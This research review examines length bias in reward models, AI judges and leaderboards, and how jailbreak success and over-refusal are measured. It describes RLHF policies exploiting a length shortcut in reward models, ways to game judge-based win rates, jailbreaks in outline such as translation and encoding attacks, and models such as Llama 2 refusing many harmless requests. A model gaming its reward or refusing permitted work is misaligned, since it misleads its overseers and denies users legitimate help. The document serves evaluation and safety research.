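*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced a toolkit for simulating preference training cheaply and checked the simulation against real people. Sixteen crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from a small open model. They preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time.

Later public votes also favored longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, visitors vote between two anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style features to the Bradley–Terry model that turns these votes into rankings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the next largest, for the number of lists, was 0.031. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by users of the company's chat application. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and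 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

Votes like these don't show whether people like length itself or something that comes with it. The users in the 2025 data also preferred answers that took longer to load, although few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggested that users associate a long wait with a more thorough answer, but acknowledged that unmeasured factors might explain the pattern. LMSYS gave a similar warning about length, because step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

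The preference for longer answers also has limits. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, found that people tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. The instructions given to labellers also affect the preference. After Stiennon and colleagues had found that length affected ratings of summaries, OpenAI changed the question in its next summarisation project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Labellers treated each summary's length as its budget and judged which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. That question suits summaries better than chat, where users seldom say how long an answer they want.

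### The reward model learns a shortcut

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked answer length through the whole training process on three public preference datasets, using LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. All three datasets concern helpfulness, but their preferences come from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared the answers. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, such as one to be unhelpful, so nobody compared them.

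| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Pairs of answers | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers. The raters' preference for longer answers is weakest in the WebGPT data, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. The raters' preference can't fully explain this, so the reward model must have amplified that preference.

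To see how, the team trained reward models for several passes through the data and tracked the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned very little about which answer was better. When the model was confident, it nearly always chose the longer answer in the pairs it got right, and usually did so in the pairs it got wrong. Length was therefore one of the strongest features it had learned, probably because length is much easier to detect than accuracy or relevance. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate.

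Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same shortcut in reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They treated length as a confounder, meaning that it accompanies good answers in the training data but isn't why people prefer them. Score and length had correlations of 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model. These are weaker than Singhal's, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Shen and Zheng's were calculated across a whole test set of different prompts.

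The harmlessness data may also have weakened the link between length and reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone, its scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and reinforcement learning against it did not lengthen answers. This is unsurprising, since refusals are short. This evidence suggests that verbosity comes from training for helpfulness.

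### How much of the reward gain came from length

On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens before reinforcement learning to 230 after it. *AlpacaFarm* had reported a similar change, from 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it is presumably in characters too, since the models could write at most 300 tokens.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, its supervised fine-tuned model listed them in a sentence, while the model trained with RLHF explained each one. Summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) grew less, from an average of 132 characters before preference training to 161 after training on human preferences and 164 after training on AI preferences.

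Training might have improved the answers in many ways and lengthened them as a side effect. To check, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward had risen within each bucket. The total is

$$G = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in it. If the policy had improved without relying on length, $G$ would be close to the overall rise in reward. On WebGPT, the overall rise was 0.82 and $G$ was 0.02. The team put the part that did not come from greater length at 2%.

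| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Standard RLHF's win rate against the supervised model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Stack was a partial exception. Its answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy could gain little by making them longer. Technical questions may also let a reward model learn features other than length.

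"Not due to length" has a narrow meaning here. A 200-token answer usually contains more facts and explanation than a 100-token one, and the calculation counts all the extra reward for that content as due to length. It also measures the reward model's scores rather than quality.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which the team dropped the learned reward model and trained a policy with this reward:

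$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $N$ is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT. The reward depends only on length and is highest when the answer is exactly $N$ tokens long. A policy trained on this reward beat the supervised model 56% of the time on WebGPT, nearly matching the 58% for standard RLHF.

A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, judged these contests. At least on WebGPT, the panel does not seem to have simply rewarded length, although the simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* had preferred longer answers 64% of the time. Answers from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, just 18 more than the supervised model's and about half as many as standard RLHF's. Taking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate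 was only 48%. Training towards a target length must have changed the answers in some other way, perhaps by getting rid of very short or badly formed ones.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that the learned reward added little more strongly than the claim that the judges wanted length. Even the first claim does not hold on Stack, where the length-only policy won only 43% of direct comparisons with the standard policy, so the learned reward had contributed something there.

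### Why a small bonus has a large effect

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to the supervised model, so it may seem odd that a slight bias in the reward could double the length of answers. The mathematics of RLHF explains why. Without the term for predicting ordinary text, the best possible policy multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward $r$:

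$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the training objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

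Now compare a long and a short answer to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{long}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{short}}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_{\mathrm{long}}\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_{\mathrm{short}}\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{long}} - r_{\mathrm{short}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Singhal and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$. Suppose the two answers are equally good and the reward model gives the longer one a bonus of 0.1 for its length. The last factor is then $e^{0.1/0.04} = e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If the supervised model was equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy writes the longer one about 12 times as often as the shorter.

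Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 means that a rater would choose the longer answer only 52.5% of the time. Training raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$, this is the 25th power, which gives a factor of about 12 in favour of the longer answer. Tripling $\beta$ to 0.12 reduces the factor to 2.3, which still favours the longer answer.

Differences in quality are amplified in the same way. If the shorter answer earned an extra 0.2 for accuracy, it would be 12 times as likely as the longer one, despite the length bonus. The bonus decides the outcome when the reward model's scores don't otherwise separate the two answers, as was true of most pairs in its training data.

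Real training stops short of this optimum. The runs on these datasets lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and the average length also depends on how many long and short answers the supervised model can produce. But an experiment by Shen and colleagues fits the prediction that a weaker KL penalty gives length more influence. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with and without the penalty. The summaries were more than four times as long without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones, 58% to 42%.

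### Attempts to remove the effect

Singhal and colleagues first changed the reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. They tried tripling the KL penalty, subtracting reward for length, ignoring answers above a length limit, and rescaling the rewards to steady the training. None of these worked on all three datasets. In every case, answers were still longer than the supervised model's, and reward scores were lower than with standard RLHF.

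Rescaling came closest on WebGPT. It cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators still chose its answers over standard ones 49% of the time. On RLCD, it cut only 12 tokens and the win rate was 41%. The length penalty stopped training from raising the reward on WebGPT and Stack, and ignoring long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD. The stronger KL penalty nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers but made RLCD answers slightly longer than standard training did.

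These failures make sense if length is most of what the reward model has to offer. A developer who blocks that route leaves the policy with little else to optimise. The team therefore turned to the preference data and trained new reward models in three ways:

- **Balancing.** They grouped pairs by difference in length and discarded some until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each group.
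- **Truncation.** They kept the middle half of the data, ranked by the earlier reward model's confidence.
- **Mismatched answers.** They added pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to some other question, so that length is no guide to the winner.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
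|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and slightly reversed it, but it left the reward model barely better than chance. Without length as a cue, the model learned almost nothing from the comparisons. Balancing also shrank an already small dataset, by at least 11% given how often the longer answer won, so lack of data may partly explain the poor performance. The team did not train a policy against that reward model.

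Results were again better on Stack, where the policy trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and still beat standard RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation with length, presumably because other features of the preferred answers were also correlated with length.

Adding mismatched answers roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten the answers. On RLCD, they grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard training, and lost more often than they won.

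Shen and colleagues tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a smaller one with 560 million, combining their scores to predict each human choice. They added random noise to the small model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so that the small model would learn crude features such as length. Since the small model accounted for length, the main one was less likely to learn it. The team then discarded the small model and used the main one for reinforcement learning.

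For a policy based on Alpaca, an open chat model, standard RLHF raised the average answer length from 513 to 689 (apparently in characters), while the corrected reward raised it to 586. Human judges gave the corrected policy a win rate of 57% against standard RLHF and 54% against the supervised model, with ties counting as half a win. These win rates hint that standard RLHF made the supervised model slightly worse, though the judges saw only a limited number of answers.

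The correction was incomplete. The team also trained a policy using only the small, length-focused model and scored the results with five reward models. On one of the two test sets, four of them ranked this policy above every other, including the two with the correction built in. The fifth, based on a different language model, GPT-J, ranked it last. Agreement between similar reward models is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved. The paper says the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

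Some developers adopted simpler corrections. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes balancing the preference data for the chat model ChatGLM within ranges of length. By 2026, some reward models were biased towards long answers and others against them. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several of the best recent ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padded answers so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

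### When the longer answer is better

A reward model that gave no weight to length would also mispredict what people prefer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews later evidence, balancing the data and splitting length into a separate score both reduce the correlation between reward and length. But they also lower overall accuracy and more than double the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response.

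Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argued in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. They divided an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which usually grows with length. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred a single copy of an answer to the same answer repeated three times, which suggests that it didn't favor length for its own sake. It also marked down answers padded with unrelated details.

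People also strongly preferred detail. When the team asked GPT-4 for concise answers, human judges preferred them to its normal answers only 11% of the time. Detailed answers won 62% of the time. All ten reward models in the study scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. When the team compared the concise answers with others of similar length, the concise answers' win rate rose to 30%. Much of their original disadvantage therefore came from being shorter, which includes the effect of leaving out information.

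The argument is persuasive about deliberate padding but less so about the ordinary verbosity of chat models, which tends to consist of related but unnecessary material. Hu and colleagues used a measure of information that rises with word count and does not account for whether the reader needed the extra facts. In one of their examples, a model asked to decide whether a tweet was offensive wrote hundreds of words, and GPT-4 rated this answer above a shorter one that people liked better.

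Longer answers often add both useful and useless material. In one of Singhal's WebGPT examples, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before RLHF, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After RLHF, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then went through all the other options and gave a muddled account of the physics. A reward model should prefer the second answer, but the policy it trains will learn the digressions along with the correction.

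None of these experiments establishes how much of people's preference for length is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) still listed as an open question whether human preferences are independent of length. The maths problems that Fein and colleagues used avoid this difficulty because padding a correct solution leaves it correct and adds nothing the student needs, but most requests to a chat model have no such fixed standard.

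People may also prefer longer answers without benefiting from them. In a small user study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, but they were also more likely to report scanning them than reading them in full. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined an AI tutor's replies to students who said they were confused. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. The study did not vary length experimentally, and harder questions may have drawn longer replies.

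## Measuring both faults without being misled by the grader (2023–2025)

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most studies of either fault use programs to grade answers. Early model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers, tended to pick the longer answer. Early programs for grading jailbreaks often counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. These errors made wordy models and weak attacks look better than they were.

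### Model judges and long answers

Model judges became popular in 2023, partly through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. To test judges for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version of 21 answers, while GPT-4 preferred only two.

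That test covers only repetition, which is easy to spot. Extra detail had a much larger effect on GPT-4, as the AlpacaEval leaderboard showed. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers had not corrected for length, because people in their earlier data had shown a similar bias toward longer answers. But once other developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's bias.

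Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model could gain from the grader's preference for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information. Only that one sentence of instruction changed.

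### Taking length out of a win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

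where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the tested model's general advantage. The middle term covers length. It takes the difference in length between the two answers, $z_m$ and $z_b$, and divides it by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less, and $\phi_{m,b}$ sets the strength of the whole effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty and the $\psi$ values allow for models that do better or worse on difficult instructions.

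The team estimated the difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change the other models' scores.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

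Suppose a model is as good as the baseline and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the regression predicts a 68% chance of winning, and if it is two standard deviations longer, 72%. Without the length term, the chance is 50% in both cases.

The table gives win rates for four of the models that Dubois and colleagues prompted to be concise or detailed.

| Model | Original: concise | Original: detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Length-controlled: detailed |
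|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the other two models, the gap between concise and detailed answers hardly shrank in percentage points (from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1), although it did shrink relative to their scores. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

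Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters also favour longer answers, so if the improvement is real, the judge's bias towards length was probably stronger than theirs. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places. The models that fell most were open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been tuning them to score well with the judge.

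A developer could still game the corrected score by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute those losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on a set of GPT-4 answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on the length term to limit its use when the model's general quality could explain the result. This reduced the gamed win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

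The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, so it measures quality with length held constant rather than verbosity. The correction removes some of the credit for longer answers even when the question needs more explanation. It also removes the bonus a model gets for rambling, but adds no penalty for wasting the reader's time.

It is unclear whether developers still relied on length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2026, when its baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, was badly out of date. MT-Bench was still in use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used its questions and other tests to compare five judges, and found that length bias now varies between model families. When the longer answer added only filler, three judges still tended to prefer it, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer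 one. A regression can detect a bias in either direction, but researchers have to refit it whenever they change the judge.

Features other than length can also mislead a model judge. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, reported that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Style control and the Llama 4 Maverick dispute

The style correction that LMSYS introduced for Chatbot Arena in August 2024 works in a similar way. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

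$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\cdot z\big)$$

where the $\beta$ values are the models' strengths and $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers. The features were length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each, LMSYS divided the difference by the total for both answers, then normalised the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal (20/1,020, or about 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33). Unlike AlpacaEval's length coefficient, $\gamma$ is the same for every model.

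Controlling for both length and formatting changed several models' ranks considerably. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, dropped from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, so formatting affected its rank more than length did.

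GPT-4o mini's high rank had already puzzled people who followed the field. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's lists and line breaks, and to Claude's refusal of slightly too many requests. So over-refusal was affecting a ranking that many readers took as a measure of general quality. Style control does not correct for this, although LMSYS noted that one could add phrases associated with refusal as another feature.

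In April 2025, the operators of the Arena, by then called LMArena, had a public dispute with Meta over its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered a version it labelled experimental, and its launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised that version's score of 1417. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public release lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a customised model, optimised for human preference.

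LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) described the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. LMArena also changed its policies and added the public version to the ranking. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, so Meta had not clearly broken a rule, though it did not mention that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. In an interview that Willison quoted in May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said such benchmarks were often skewed towards uses unlike what ordinary people do with a product.

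The original style control did not cover emoji or tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described an extension that added controls for both. More extensions will probably be needed, because developers can always optimise for a feature that nobody has measured yet. Researchers were still analysing Arena votes in 2026.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Attack success rates in 2023 were even harder to compare than win rates. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different ways of evaluating automated attacks in earlier papers. Many researchers used string matching, in which a program searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. With this kind of grader, changing how many tokens the model could write changed the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixed the limit at 512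 tokens.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 involve only text and 110 also involve an image. An attack succeeds if the model's answer exhibits the behaviour or is clearly an attempt at it. For example, malicious code counts as a success even if it does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. For copyrighted text, however, they required the model to actually reproduce the text. A classifier based on Llama 2 does most of the grading.

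In *JailbreakBench* (2024), Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues measured success by a judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer fulfils the harmful request. Because the results depend on the judge, they tested six candidates on 300 prompts and answers labelled by three experts, who agreed about 95% of the time. String matching agreed with the experts' majority verdict on only 56% of the examples and wrongly reported a jailbreak in 64.2% of the harmless ones. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, agreed on 90.7%, about the same as GPT-4. They chose Llama 3 because nobody could change it without their knowledge.

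Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks, the opposite error to string matching. This supports Zhou and colleagues' decision to trust GPT-4 when it disagreed with Llama Guard about their multi-turn conversations.

JailbreakBench covers 100 harmful requests and stores the prompts and answers behind each reported result so other researchers can check them. But by default it cuts answers off at 150 tokens, too short to show whether a model would have given complete and useful help.

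### Empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that a jailbreak matters only if the answer helps the attacker. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that merely translated requests into a little-spoken language, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests with answers that a grader can check. A language model grades each response with the formula

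$$\mathrm{score} = (1-\mathrm{refused})\times\frac{\mathrm{specific}+\mathrm{convincing}}{2}$$

Here, "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates the response from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A response that complies but gets 2 out of 5 on both ratings scores 0.25. HarmBench would count the same response as a full success if it were clearly an attempt at the task.

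To compare graders, Souly and colleagues used 17 jailbreaks to collect 1,361 responses from four models. Five people rated each response, and the median rating was the human score. The table shows how much each automatic grader's scores exceeded the human scores on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated with the human ranking.

| Grader | Average excess over human score | Rank correlation |
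|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | 0.208 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o mini | 0.012 | 0.85 |

String matching overrated the average response by almost half the scale. Its ranking was also negatively correlated with the human one, so a researcher who used it to find the most dangerous jailbreaks would tend to pick the wrong ones. Part of the gap between the graders and the human ratings arises because some graders were built to detect rule-breaking rather than usefulness, but string matching measures neither.

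The team then ran 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. On GPT-4o, only two jailbreaks averaged above 0.5, and most scored far below the success rates their inventors had reported. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low individual scores did not mean the model was safe.

Souly and colleagues suspected that so many answers were useless because jailbreaks made the models less capable, and they tested this in two ways. First, they gave jailbroken versions of harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained to remove its safety tuning. Dolphin was willing to answer such requests anyway, so any drop in score had to come from a loss of ability. Second, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower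 performance the most. An odd format or encoding gets past the safety tuning because it is unfamiliar, which also makes the task harder.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) confirmed that a jailbreak could reduce a model's usefulness by as much as 91%, and found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the size of the loss. It also found that more capable models did not lose less. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 results on much stronger models suggest the opposite, so the empty answers that jailbreaks produced in 2024 are a poor guide to what they produce today.

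StrongREJECT and HarmBench measure different risks. A model that attempts a dangerous task and fails has weak safeguards, which will matter more once its developer improves its abilities. HarmBench detects this weakness, but StrongREJECT largely misses it. StrongREJECT is better for estimating how much help an attacker gets now. However, it includes only questions that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so a high score does not mean that the model gave the attacker anything new. HarmBench is better in this respect because it includes 100 "contextual" behaviours, which refer to specific background material. HarmBench reports that one author searched online for ten minutes per task and completed none of 20 such tasks, but about half of the tasks from two older datasets.

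Both benchmarks were in use in 2026. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT was among the best, and HarmBench's older classifier was still competitive. This supports the results of Souly and colleagues, who had tested their own grader. But no grader is reliable everywhere. HarmBench's classifier had almost no average error in Souly and colleagues' data, while Chao and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless cases, many of them ordinary answers to innocent questions that contain alarming words.

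Scores also depend on the model that applies the scoring rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied StrongREJECT's instructions with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and cautioned that nobody had independently checked that model's accuracy as a grader. Some attacks in the study used the same model to write prompts or select promising attempts, which could bias the results in their favour. It is less clear how widely researchers still used JailbreakBench. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a newer standard in October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses paired tests to measure how much a system's safety declines under attack.

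### Counting refusals of harmless requests

In JailbreakBench's first results, three of the four attacks succeeded on 3% or fewer of the requests to Llama 2. Judged by these attacks, the model looked very safe. But Chao and colleagues had also written a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, on the same topic, and Llama 2 refused more than 60% of those. (The fourth attack succeeded 90% of the time, so all that refusing did not even make the model robust.)

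The table compares four imaginary models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each model either refuses a harmful request or gives the help requested. The last column shows a combined score, $2T(1-O)/(T+1-O)$, where $T$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $O$ is the share of harmless requests refused. The formula comes from *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take audio.

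| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Balanced | 95 | 5 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Cautious | 100 | 10 | 0% | 0.95 |

The model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe and beats the balanced model when only attack success rate is measured. The combined score shows that this model is useless, but it hardly distinguishes the balanced model from the cautious one because it weights both kinds of error equally. Most people would choose the cautious model for requests about biological weapons but not for cooking questions, so it is better to report both rates than to rely on any single score.

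*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of over-refusal, has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds in a garden. It also has 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, to catch models that answer everything. With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were safe because of their setting, such as a video game. It fully or partly refused every unsafe question. An unmoderated model from Mistral fully refused less than 1% of the safe questions and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and 97.5% of the unsafe ones.

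Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to what they called lexical overfitting. If the word "kill" appears mostly in harmful requests during safety tuning, a model may learn to refuse any prompt that contains it. They could not check the training data, but the pattern of refusals fits this explanation. Removing Meta's system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals to 14%, so the tuning was not the only cause.

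XSTest is still used, but it is easier for newer models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of XSTest's safe questions and Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.4%. Each question is a single short English sentence, and some are contrived, so a good result is weak evidence of how a model handles longer conversations or specialised work.

OR-Bench is newer and much larger. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), it includes about 80,000 safe prompts that may trigger refusals, a harder set of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on OR-Bench and other datasets. The table gives some of their OR-Bench results.

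| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so this does not prove that the two faults are independent. But the individual models show that refusing more is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Qwen2.5 was low on both faults, while Airavata, a model for Hindi, was high on both. However, none of the requests used a jailbreak, so Qwen2.5's result does not show how well it would resist one.

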